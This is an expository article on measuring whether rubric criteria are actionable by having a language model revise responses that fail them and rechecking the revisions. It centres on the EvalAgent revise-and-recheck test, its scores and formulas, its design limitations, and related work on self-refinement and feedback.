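# Testing whether an evaluation criterion is actionable by having a model revise a failing response

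## What it means for a criterion to be actionable

An evaluation criterion is one stated requirement that a piece of work can meet or fail to meet, such as "the talk should state a clear research question". Several criteria used together make up a rubric, or checklist. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. People who build and test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now use them for work that has no answer key, such as a eulogy or a travel plan. A program cannot check such work the way it checks a sum, and a single mark out of ten does not show the writer what to fix.

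The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces, divided into units that an evaluator can verify one by one. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. At that scale, the judge that decides whether a response meets each criterion is usually a language model rather than a person. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that gives the judge each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one criterion does not affect the verdict on another. The judge answers that the response meets the criterion, that it does not, or that there is too little information to decide.

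A model can also use the verdicts to revise a response that failed some criteria, and developers can turn the verdicts into a reward for training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model that writes the criteria sorts them into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and attaches a weight to each. Unlike scoring, revision and training both require that the model be able to do something about the criterion. If every attempt at a task fails it, the criterion adds the same zero to each attempt's reward and so gives training no reason to favor one attempt over another.

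One run of the revise-and-recheck test might start with the request "Help me draft an academic talk on coffee intake vs research productivity", taken from *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that collects criteria from expert advice on the web. Suppose a model answers with a title, a short history of the coffee bean and some facts about caffeine. The criterion is that the talk should state a clear research question. Given the request, the draft and the criterion, the judge finds no research question and fails the draft. A reviser, which may be the same model that wrote the draft, receives the draft and the criterion and rewrites the opening to ask whether researchers who drink more coffee publish more papers. The judge checks the new version against the same criterion and passes it.

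A critique would have given the reviser more help because it points to the fault in one particular response: "your second paragraph lists facts about caffeine and never gets to what you want to find out." The criterion could apply to any academic talk, so a reviser who has only the criterion must still find where the draft goes wrong. Annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) keep criteria separate from critiques by writing their yes/no items from the request before seeing any candidate response, and by leaving out any item that depends on the features of a particular response.

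A criterion is actionable when a given reviser can use it to turn a response that fails it into one that meets it. Wadhwa and colleagues define the term in much the same way and measure it by running the revision. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses the word to mean checkable. Its instructions for the model that generates criteria put "actionable" and "objective" under one heading and explain the pair as describing an "observable, verifiable quality or error" in the text. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, is closer to the definition used here. It scores a review comment from 1 to 5 according to whether the paper's authors would know what to do after reading it, and how to do it. However, the rater only imagines the revision, while the revise-and-recheck test requires the reviser to carry it out.

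### A relation among four things

Whether a criterion is actionable depends on the criterion itself, the response being revised, the reviser, and the judge who decides what counts as meeting the criterion.

If a draft of the coffee talk already hints at a question, a reviser only needs to add one sentence. The same reviser may fail on a draft that lists brewing methods, because that draft needs a new argument.

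Revisers also differ in how many failures they can repair. On criteria written by people, Wadhwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 66% of the initial failures and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 58%. But each model revised its own drafts, so the two were repairing different failures, and the gap does not measure revising skill alone. A training experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the models took the same benchmarks before and after training. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to aim at a requested length and to count the words in their own output. The models' scores on three benchmarks of length instructions rose by about 21 points on average. The experiment tested first attempts, not revisions, but a reviser needs the same skill to bring a draft to a set length.

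Whether a criterion appears actionable can also depend on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score the output of three AI research systems on 931 criteria. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One judge might accept "what does coffee do for us?" as a clear research question, while another might require something measurable. The same revision would then make the criterion look easier to act on under the first judge than under the second.

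The wording of the criterion also matters, but how much depends on the model. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and varied only the phrasing. When the request changed from "Answer using exactly N words" to a sentence with the number at its end, compliance by Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7%, while compliance by Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 59.3% to 60.0%. Careful proofreading would not have caught every such problem or shown which models would be affected. All five human annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires an exact count, yet across eleven models it lowered compliance by 12.2 points compared with the plain form.

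Language models usually sample text with some randomness, so a reviser given the same draft and criterion may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Strictly speaking, actionability therefore depends on how often the reviser succeeds, rather than whether it can succeed at all.

### Checkable, specific, relevant, satisfiable

These qualities are separate, though people who write about feedback often praise them together and a good criterion may well have all of them. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of feedback in peer review, already rates actionability separately from specificity, groundedness, relevance and helpfulness.

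A line of code can check the criterion "The talk should be exactly 250 words long", but a model can find it hard to meet. In June 2026 Zhan and colleagues requested answers of only 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plain wording of the request, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, 62.7%. A reviser with a word-counting tool would find the task much easier, so whether a criterion is actionable depends partly on the reviser. A criterion can also be easy to act on but hard to check. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" as an example of a bad criterion, because it offers the grader no threshold, example or decision rule. A reviser could still respond sensibly by defining a term or adding a missing finding, but two judges might then disagree about whether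 that was enough.

A criterion can be specific without being actionable, though the two are easy to confuse because vague advice is so often useless. The criterion "the third slide should give the speaker's own correlation between cups per day and papers per year, to two decimal places" is precise, but a reviser without the speaker's data can comply only by making up a number. "The talk should be shorter" is much less precise, yet almost any reviser can follow it by cutting material. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), a study of coaching feedback for rock climbers, distinguishes the two by time: specificity is precision about the current movement, while actionability guides future adjustments.

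The figures in Wadhwa and colleagues also don't show repair rates rising with specificity. Human-written criteria had the highest specificity score, 0.21, and revisers repaired 58% to 66% of the failures on them. Criteria from a model simply asked for thirty of them had the lowest score, 0.09, and revisers repaired 75% to 77%. The specificity score is a rough proxy that measures only how rare a criterion's words are, so this comparison is weak evidence.

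The criterion "the talk should be profound" is relevant, since an audience would surely prefer a profound talk, but a reviser can't tell from it whether to add a paradox, a bigger claim or a quotation. *RbtAct* gives its lowest actionability grade to remarks of this kind, such as "improve experiments". A criterion can also be actionable but irrelevant. Any reviser can put the word "moreover" into a talk twice, but that doesn't improve the talk. Real rubrics contain less obvious cases. For example, a reviser can act on "Does not fabricate data" by deleting every figure in the draft. The instructions for pruning criteria in *Rubricon* (2026) single this out as a poor criterion because an empty response passes it.

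A higher usefulness rating does not mean a higher repair rate either. Wadhwa and colleagues' annotators gave their highest utility rating, 2.94 out of 3, to criteria taken from the user's instruction. Revisers repaired only 52% to 58% of the failures on those criteria, compared with 74% to 79% on the web-derived criteria, which the annotators rated at 2.46. Selection probably explains part of this gap. The model had seen the instruction when it wrote the first draft, so the requirements it still missed are likely to be the ones that are hard to meet.

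Lastly, a criterion may be satisfiable in principle but beyond a particular reviser's abilities. A speaker with a camera can easily satisfy "The talk should open with a photograph of the speaker's laboratory", but a reviser that produces only text cannot. Wadhwa and colleagues encountered this problem with a criterion calling for data in the form of charts, which they considered valid although none of their models could draw one. Sometimes a change of method is enough to let a reviser satisfy the same criterion. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked GPT-4.1 for passages of an exact length between 1 and 1,000 words. It hit the target 1.9% of the time with a plain request and 94.2% of the time when instructed to print a countdown marker before every word.

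A revision that genuinely meets the criterion proves that the criterion could be satisfied for that response, but a failed revision shows only that this reviser did not satisfy it on that attempt.

### What the test takes for granted

The test on the coffee talk shows that "state a clear research question" is actionable only if four premises hold. Later sections examine each one.

1. The first draft really failed. If it contained a research question that the judge overlooked, the reviser had nothing to repair, and a second reading of the unchanged draft might have passed it.

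2. The criterion caused the change. The reviser also had a second attempt at the task, and perhaps a message that the first had failed. Either might have produced a research question without the criterion. A control revision, made with no criterion or with an irrelevant one, would show how much a second attempt achieves by itself.

3. The revised draft really meets the criterion. A sentence ending in a question mark may satisfy the judge even if the rest of the talk never tries to answer it.

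4. The result holds beyond this reviser. One pass shows that one model could use the criterion on one draft. People choosing criteria for a rubric generally want to know about other drafts and other models too, including models that do not exist yet, and a teacher would want to know about students.

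## How the revise-and-recheck test works and what it found

Wadhwa and colleagues introduced the test in April 2025 as one of several measures for comparing lists of criteria. Their main subject was EvalAgent, a system that writes such lists. They wanted it to find requirements that users leave out, sometimes because they don't know the conventions of a genre and sometimes because stating them would feel redundant. For example, someone who asks for help with an academic talk is unlikely to add that it should focus on big-picture questions. A writer might be unable to act on such requirements, so the researchers had models revise responses that didn't meet them.

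### Where the criteria came from

EvalAgent generates criteria by looking up how to do the task. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, handles every step that involves reading or writing. It first turns the user's instruction into three search queries, such as "How to write an engaging fight scene?" for a story that contains one. The system fetches 30 Google results for each query. The model rates each page from 1 to 5 for apparent expertise and from 0 to 2 for relevance to the instruction, and the system keeps the best five. From each of these, the model extracts an answer to the query, for example that a fight scene should vary its pacing. It then merges the answers, rewrites each point as "the response should…" so that a judge can answer yes or no, removes points that don't apply, and ranks the rest by relevance. An instruction yields 22 criteria on average.

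Wadhwa and colleagues compared these web-derived criteria with criteria from three other sources. Instruction decomposition splits the user's request into its explicit requirements, about six per instruction. For the model-prompted list, a model writes thirty criteria from the instruction alone. The human criteria, about nine per instruction, came with the datasets.

"Human" is a loose label for these criteria. In two of the seven datasets, a language model wrote the criteria and people only checked them. In another, students had criticized chatbot answers to their own requests, and the researchers rewrote these critiques as general criteria. In a fourth, each criterion was the description of the top grade on a five-point scale, which can combine many requirements. One required a two-day walking tour of Paris to be efficient and realistic, include every compulsory sight and dish, and fit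 in all the optional ones. A revision that misses one of these requirements may fail the whole criterion.

### The procedure

The researchers sampled 200 writing instructions, though their breakdown by dataset adds up to 203. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote a first response to every instruction without seeing any criteria beyond any in the instruction itself.

GPT-4o mini then judged each response against one criterion at a time. The prompt gave it the role of a teacher evaluating a student's answer, along with the instruction, the answer and the criterion. The model reasoned step by step and ended with "therefore, the answer is yes" or "therefore, the answer is no".

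After a "no" from the judge, the model that wrote the response had to revise it. The editing prompt contains the instruction, the response, a statement that the response does not satisfy the criterion, and a request to edit it until it does. It leaves out the judge's reasoning, which could have served as a critique of that particular response. It also has no request to keep the rest of the response unchanged, so the model is free to rewrite everything.

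The judge checked the revision with the same prompt as before. Nothing in that prompt marked the text as a revision, so the judge had no cue to be more lenient the second time.

The reviser edits the original response separately for each failed criterion, so a draft of the coffee talk that fails eleven criteria leads to eleven new drafts. An edited pass rate of 90% therefore does not mean that any single draft meets 90% of the criteria. Meeting many criteria at once can be harder, because a change made for one may undo another. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a study that gave models up to five attempts at a task. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed four of them and its fourth failed one. The fifth fixed that failure but broke a requirement that the fourth had met.

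### The arithmetic

Wadhwa and colleagues define the result for one criterion and one response as

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{1}[f(x, y', c) = 1] - \mathbb{1}[f(x, y, c) = 1]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the first response and $c$ is the criterion. The model $G$ wrote $y$, and $y' = G(x,y,c)$ is its revision after seeing $c$. The judge $f$ returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false. The formula subtracts the verdict before revision from the verdict after it.

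For the coffee talk, the judge fails the first draft and passes the revision, so $\Delta_c = 1 - 0 = 1$. If the revision had also failed, $\Delta_c$ would be $0 - 0 = 0$. A response that passes at the start gets no revision, so its verdict stays the same and $\Delta_c = 1 - 1 = 0$. $\Delta_c$ would be −1 if a revision made a passing response fail, but this cannot happen when only failing responses go to the reviser.

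To get from single results to rates, suppose there are $N$ pairs of a response and a criterion. $P$ of them pass at the start, and the reviser repairs $R$ of the $N - P$ that fail. The initial pass rate is then $I = P/N$ and the edited pass rate is $E = (P + R)/N$. The pass-rate gain is the average of $\Delta_c$ over all pairs:

$$\Delta = E - I = \frac{R}{N}$$

The actionability score counts the same repairs but divides them by the initial failures alone:

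$$A = \frac{R}{N - P} = \frac{R/N}{1 - P/N} = \frac{E - I}{1 - I}$$

It follows that $\Delta = (1 - I) \times A$. The gain is the share of pairs that failed at first, multiplied by the share of those failures that the reviser repaired.

On the web-derived criteria, Claude's initial pass rate was 0.51 and its edited pass rate was 0.90, a gain of 0.39. Out of every 100 pairs, 49 failed at first and the reviser repaired 39 of them, so the actionability score is 39/49, or about 0.80. The published score is 0.79 because of rounding.

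The same calculation reproduces ten of the other eleven published scores to within rounding. The exception is Llama on human criteria, where the pass rates give 0.61 but the published score is 0.58. Rounding could lower the calculated figure only to 0.59. The formula is exact when all pairs are pooled, so a different averaging method, such as computing a score for each instruction first, might explain the remaining gap.

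### What the scores show

| Reviser | Source of criteria | I | E | Δ | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Web-derived | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| | Model-prompted | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| | Human | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| | Instruction decomposition | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | Web-derived | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| | Model-prompted | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
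| | Human | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| | Instruction decomposition | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web-derived | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| | Model-prompted | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| | Human | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| | Instruction decomposition | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

All three revisers date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The scores are best read as a record of what those three models did and as an example of how the two measures behave.

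Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the web-derived criteria are the most actionable, but that conclusion depends heavily on the measure used. The web-derived criteria have the largest pass-rate gain with every reviser, 7 to 11 points above the second-place model-prompted criteria. On the actionability score, they lead by 4 points with Claude, tie with GPT-4o, and trail by one point with Llama.

The two measures disagree because the gain can be larger on criteria that first drafts often fail. If 90% of first drafts meet the criteria on one list and a reviser repairs every failure, the gain is only 0.10. If 20% pass on another list and the reviser repairs only half of the failures, the gain is 0.40. The gain cannot exceed $1 - I$, so Claude could not have gained more than 0.23 on instruction decomposition.

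Most of the web-derived criteria's lead comes from their higher failure rate. Claude's drafts failed 49% of the web-derived criteria and 38% of the model-prompted ones. If Claude had repaired 75% of the failures of each kind, the web-derived criteria would still have led by about 8 points. GPT-4o and Llama repaired web-derived failures no more often than model-prompted ones, so the higher failure rate accounts for the entire lead for those models.

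The criteria that drafts often fail show a writer what is missing, but the failure rate also depends on the quality of the drafts. Because Llama's first drafts were the worst, it had the largest gain in the table, 0.40 on the web-derived criteria, even though it repaired a smaller share of those failures than Claude or GPT-4o did and had the lowest pass rate after editing.

The actionability score removes the ceiling on the gain, but not the selection effect on instruction decomposition. The models had read these requirements before writing and met 76% to 79% of them on the first attempt, so mostly the harder ones were left to repair. For example, one instruction in the datasets is for a two-page confidentiality agreement with at most 250 words per page and a line of dashes between the pages. A model will probably define the terms and label the pages correctly the first time, and may have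 only the word limit left to repair. The scores of 0.52 to 0.58 are therefore poor evidence that stated requirements are hard to act on.

The same thing would happen to any list the writer saw in advance. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trains a writing model with the criteria attached to the request, so the model has the requirements before it starts. Such a model would probably have a higher initial pass rate in the revise-and-recheck test and leave fewer easy failures to repair.

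*RuACT* (2026), a study of training on medical and scientific questions, gives a contrasting case where nearly every first attempt fails. The researchers sampled eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and selected 100 pairs of a question and a criterion that none of the eight answers met. When they sampled new answers, 1.13% met the criterion with the ordinary prompt and 91.25% met it when the prompt included the criterion. Treating these two rates as $I$ and $E$ gives a gain of 0.90 and an actionability score of 0.91, which are close because almost everything failed at first. This is a related test and not a repeat, because the model wrote new answers instead of editing old ones. It does show that a model can repeatedly fail a criterion simply because the prompt doesn't state it.

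The edited pass rates in the table lie between 0.86 and 0.92 for every reviser and every source, so roughly one pair in ten still fails after revision wherever the criterion came from. Since $A = 1 - (1 - E)/(1 - I)$ and the edited pass rate $E$ hardly varies, even the actionability score $A$ depends mostly on how often first drafts failed in this experiment. If exactly 10% of Claude's pairs still failed for all four sources, the actionability scores would be 0.57 for instruction decomposition, 0.74 for model-prompted criteria, 0.80 for web-derived criteria and 0.63 for human criteria, close to the published scores of 0.58, 0.75, 0.79 and 0.66.

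It is unclear why about a tenth of the pairs still fail after revision. Each source may contain a similar share of requirements that a text-only model cannot meet, or the judge may reject a certain share of responses regardless of their content. The table is consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for improving the criteria.

The actionability scores are based on very different numbers of failures. If the test used every criterion, Claude failed roughly 280 of about 1,200 pairs for instruction decomposition and more than 2,000 of about 4,400 for the web-derived list. The published table has no error margins. Criteria applied to the same draft are likely to pass or fail together, which would make the effective samples smaller than these counts. Llama's one-point difference between web-derived and model-prompted criteria is too small to support a conclusion.

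### Revisions that failed

One of the failures in the paper by Wadhwa and colleagues involved a request for charts, a criterion derived from the web that no text-only model could meet. EvalAgent has a filter for criteria that do not apply. Its prompt includes a warning against criteria that would need a conversation with the user or several rounds of revision, but no warning against criteria that call for pictures.

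In the other case, a user wrote that they were getting an eight-week-old golden retriever puppy and wanted a guide for a first-time owner. One of the model-prompted criteria was that the response should highlight the benefits of adopting from a shelter or rescue. The judge found that neither GPT-4o's first response nor its revision did this. The criterion is at fault, because the user has already chosen a dog and praising shelters would not help them raise it. GPT-4o could easily have added a paragraph on shelters, and a model that followed the criterion might have passed the test by making the guide worse.

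Both cases count as a failed repair, although the first needs a better-equipped reviser and the second needs a better criterion. Someone has to read the failed repairs to tell which is which. The web-derived criteria for the same guide included a daily schedule of feeding, exercise and play, and an explanation of the grooming that golden retrievers need. GPT-4o had left both out and added them successfully when it revised. Additions like these suit the test well because the reviser can already supply the material and only needs the criterion to specify what to add.

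### How people rated the criteria

To find out whether the criteria were worth meeting, Wadhwa and colleagues had three annotators review about 700 of them, for 54 instructions. The annotators rated each criterion's utility from 1 to 3, where 2 meant "nice-to-have" and 3 meant essential, and marked whether it was obvious from the instruction.

| Source of criteria | Mean utility (1 to 3) | Share of "obvious" ratings |
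|---|---|---|
| Instruction decomposition | 2.94 | 96% |
| Human | 2.69 | 73% |
| Model-prompted | 2.67 | 78% |
| Web-derived | 2.46 | 58% |

The web-derived criteria were the least obvious, as the researchers had intended, but also the least useful by these ratings. Their average utility rating was about midway between nice-to-have and essential. The annotators agreed closely on the utility of criteria from instruction decomposition (a kappa of 0.64) but only weakly on those from the other three sources (0.25 to 0.29). Outside instruction decomposition, they agreed similarly weakly on obviousness. For example, one of three annotators thought it obvious that a caption for a dance video should include relevant emojis. People who know a genre well will find its conventions obvious, so some disagreement is expected.

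First drafts also tended to fail the less obvious criteria more often, which fits the idea that EvalAgent finds requirements a model would not come up with by itself. The human criteria were an exception. All three models met them more often on the first attempt than the model-prompted criteria, even though annotators found the human criteria slightly less obvious.

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured what share of the human criteria each list covered. On three datasets, the web-derived list alone covered 50% and the thirty model-prompted criteria covered 62%. Merging the two raised coverage to 74%, compared with 68% or 69% for sixty model-prompted criteria. Web search therefore seems to work better as a supplement to a model's own list than as a replacement for it.

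The annotators saw only the instruction and the criterion, so their ratings show what people think a good response needs, but not whether the revisions improved the responses. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested for improvement with a second rubric. GPT-5.6-Terra edited its own answers to health questions to meet one model-written criterion at a time, and the edited answers were then scored on criteria written by physicians. For 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria that the original answers had failed, the edit did not turn any physician criterion from a fail into a pass. The physicians' criteria are also incomplete, so some of those edits may have been real improvements.

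### What the design lacks

The experiment has no control revision, so the effect of a second attempt by itself is unknown. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which learns criteria from experts' comments, includes a condition in which the model revises without a rubric.

A single model judged every response, and the same model had written the web-derived criteria. Wadhwa and colleagues report no second judge for this test and no human check of the verdicts, so any false passes count toward the edited pass rate.

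They report no repeated runs either, so it is unknown how much chance affected the drafts, revisions and verdicts. Skalnes and colleagues reduce chance variation in the verdicts by asking their judge three times and taking the majority.

Each model also revised only its own drafts. Giving all three revisers the same failing drafts would have allowed a fair comparison with little extra work.

The test also doesn't check what else a revision changed, because the judge rereads the new version only for the criterion that failed. A reviser could delete half of the coffee talk while adding the research question and still get full credit. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how AI research agents revise their reports, uses two measures that would catch this. The incorporation rate is the share of targeted criteria that the revised report fully meets, which is close to the actionability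 score. The break rate is the share of previously covered criteria on which the report gets worse. Skalnes and colleagues try to prevent the damage by telling the reviser to change as little as possible and to keep meeting the criteria the response already meets.

### Later versions of the measure

Some later work uses EvalAgent without the revise-and-recheck test. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), for example, uses EvalAgent as a baseline for generating criteria in finance and compares the results with experts' rubrics. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does include a revision test, for coding agents. The researchers score an agent's work with a rubric, and another model diagnoses the work's weaknesses and turns them into concrete instructions. The agent then revises its work, and the researchers rescore it with the same rubric. Because the agent receives a critique based on the rubric, an improvement could be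 due to the rubric or the critique.

Yen and colleagues published the closest repeat of the actionability score in October 2026. Their "criterion repair" is the share of requirements failed on the first attempt that the model meets in its best later attempt. They measured it on 30 tasks requiring specialist knowledge, with five models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. With feedback from a critic that had read the grading rubric, the models repaired 73.8% of the failures overall, ranging from 69.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 77.1% for Opus 4.7. Independent new attempts with no feedback repaired 36.5%. The 2025 experiment did not include this comparison.

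These figures are close to the 74% to 79% that the 2024 models achieved on web-derived criteria, but they do not show that models have failed to improve at revision. The tasks were hard enough that the newer models almost never met every requirement on the first attempt. Each attempt also had to address all the requirements at once, whereas the 2024 models made a separate revision for each one. On the other hand, the newer models had up to four chances to revise and received written critiques instead of bare criteria.

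Revising for all the requirements together also changes the arithmetic, because a revision can now break criteria that passed before. If $B$ is the share of initially passing criteria that fail after revision, the edited pass rate becomes

$$E = I(1 - B) + A(1 - I)$$

Setting $B$ to zero gives the formula for the 2025 experiment. Yen and colleagues found that $B$ was 2.1% with rubric-based critiques. This is much smaller than the repair rate, but it applies to every criterion the first attempt met. If the first attempt met 90% of the criteria, breaking 2.1% of those would cancel about a quarter of the gain from repairing 73.8% of the rest.

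## How self-refinement made revision a measure of feedback

There are three main ways to find out whether feedback is usable: rate its wording, observe whether people act on it, or have a model apply it and see what changes. All three are still in use. The revise-and-recheck test takes the third approach, which researchers arrived at through work on self-refinement, where a model improves its own response without outside feedback.

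### Rating the wording

Learning Commons publishes software for judging feedback to students. Its Revision Actionability evaluator, last updated in June 2026, assesses whether a comment gives a student a clear next step that they could reasonably take without asking for more information. It looks for a directive verb, such as "add" or "clarify", or a focused question. It also considers whether the comment makes clear what to revise and goes beyond remarks like "this is incomplete", and whether the student's work needs a next step at all.

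By these standards, "add a sentence to your opening that says what you want to find out" rates well and "your opening is weak" rates badly. A comment can be rated without anyone revising anything, so a teacher could check it before sending it.

Clear wording doesn't make advice correct. Suppose a student has written that coffee drinking correlates with publishing more papers. The comment "in your second paragraph, replace 'correlates with' with 'causes'" has a directive verb, an exact target and a clear next step, but following it would turn a careful claim into an unsupported one. A rating based on wording can also be too harsh. "I stopped believing you on slide four" contains no instruction, yet an experienced speaker may know exactly what to do about it.

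### Watching what people do

*RbtAct* studied how authors responded to peer reviews at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. It split the reviews into single comments and matched each to the part of the authors' reply that addressed it, which gave 75,542 pairs from 4,825 papers. GPT-5 then sorted the replies by what the authors had done. They had already made a concrete revision in 44.3% of the pairs, promised a specific one in 10.0%, and made a vague promise in 2.7%. They defended the paper without changing it in 41.1%, and deflected or reframed the comment in 1.8%. GPT-5's labels matched human labels 89% of the time.

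The researchers used these outcomes to train Llama-3.1-8B to write review comments. They paired comments on the same aspect of the same paper and trained the model to prefer the one that had led to more action.

An author's reaction depends on more than how usable the comment was. Authors had made revisions after 60.6% of the comments on figures, tables and organization, but after only 32.9% of those on novelty. A confusing chart is easier to fix than a lack of originality, and authors may defend their paper because the reviewer is wrong. Since they want the paper accepted, they may make a pointless change to please a reviewer, or promise a change they never make. The researchers acknowledge that replies can contain strategic promises and show only what happened during the review period. They also dropped comments that had no clear matching reply, which probably removed some that the authors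 ignored.

Human experts rated the actionability of the trained model's comments at 3.46 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.38 for comments from GPT-5-chat, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained model's comments never went to authors who could act on them, so the model was evaluated by ratings even though it had been trained on what people did.

### Critiques and the revisions they allow

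Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text, criticize such summaries and rewrite them. In one example, the task was to summarize the setting of a story whose king turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The first answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should mention the video game, and the revised answer did.

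People rated how helpful the critiques were. In a separate experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. Those with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, mostly by adopting the model's critiques. People can adopt a bad critique as easily as a good one, so the researchers included summaries that a person had deliberately made misleading. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them.

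Saunders and colleagues also had the model revise the same answer with and without a critique. The revision without a critique served as a control, which the EvalAgent experiment of 2025 lacked. Revisions with a critique appeared to do better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. The results were noisy, and small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best one also did well, possibly better than using critiques. The experiment therefore gave little reason to think that one ordinary critique adds much to a second attempt.

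### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned critique and revision into a loop that needs only one model and no extra training. The model $M$ receives a request $x$ and writes a first response $y_0$. In each round $t$ it writes feedback on its latest response and then revises:

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

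The symbol $\|$ joins pieces of text, and $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$ are prompts containing worked examples of feedback and revision. The model sees all its earlier drafts and feedback so it can avoid repeating mistakes. In the experiments, the loop ran for at most four rounds.

The worked examples show the model how to write actionable and specific feedback. Madaan and colleagues define feedback as actionable if it contains a concrete action that would probably improve the output, and specific if it identifies the phrases to change. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. The feedback is specific because it identifies the loop as the reason the program is slow, and actionable because it recommends the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Under this definition, a reader can decide whether feedback is actionable without having a model revise the output.

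Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. It raised scores by about 20 points on average, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 when the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and from 92.9 to 93.1 in mathematics.

Some tasks benefited from several rounds of revision. On the sentence-writing task, the average score across the three models was 29.0 for the first draft, 40.3 after one revision and 49.7 after three. A test that allows only one revision, as EvalAgent's does, may therefore understate what a reviser can do with a piece of feedback.

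To test how much feedback quality mattered, the researchers replaced specific feedback with generic feedback or removed feedback entirely. For a slow program, specific feedback might be "avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", while generic feedback would be "improve the efficiency of the code". With no feedback, the model could still revise its work.

| Task | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific, actionable feedback |
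|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimization | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Sentiment reversal | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
| Acronym generation | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

The scores for code are the percentage of programs that the model optimized. The other two tasks had no automatic measure, so their scores come from preference judgments. Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, though it beat generic feedback by only 1.5 points on code. ChatGPT's first attempts at the code task scored 23.9, so revising without feedback produced 0.9 points of the total 3.6-point gain. Sentiment reversal, in which the model rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion, failed completely without feedback.

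The researchers also checked whether the loop helped merely by giving the model more attempts. They had ChatGPT write four separate responses with no feedback or revision, and people still preferred the refined response to all four.

### Separating the critic from the reviser

In Self-Refine, one model writes the response, gives feedback on it and revises it, so a better result could come from better feedback or better revising. *LLMRefine* (2023) describes a system that uses a different model for each job. The feedback can be free text, a number, or a yes or no.

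Wadhwa led the work on both EvalAgent and *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024). For the 2024 paper, Wadhwa and colleagues trained smaller models to criticize and revise by imitating GPT-4. The critic comments on individual sentences of a document-based response, and the reviser then receives the document, the response and the combined comments. Because the critic and reviser are separate models, an experimenter can compare two pieces of feedback fairly by keeping the reviser fixed and changing only the feedback.

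In *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook et al., 2024), a model turned the user's instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions, answered them about a response, and used the answers to revise it. The 2025 EvalAgent experiment also had a model revise a response after a "no", but used the outcome of the revision to score the criterion.

### The objection that models cannot correct themselves

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models often struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. A model that could recognize its mistake might not have made it, and asking it to check its work gives it no new information.

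The mathematics results in *Self-Refine* support the same conclusion. The loop raised scores by at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Gains rose to over 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

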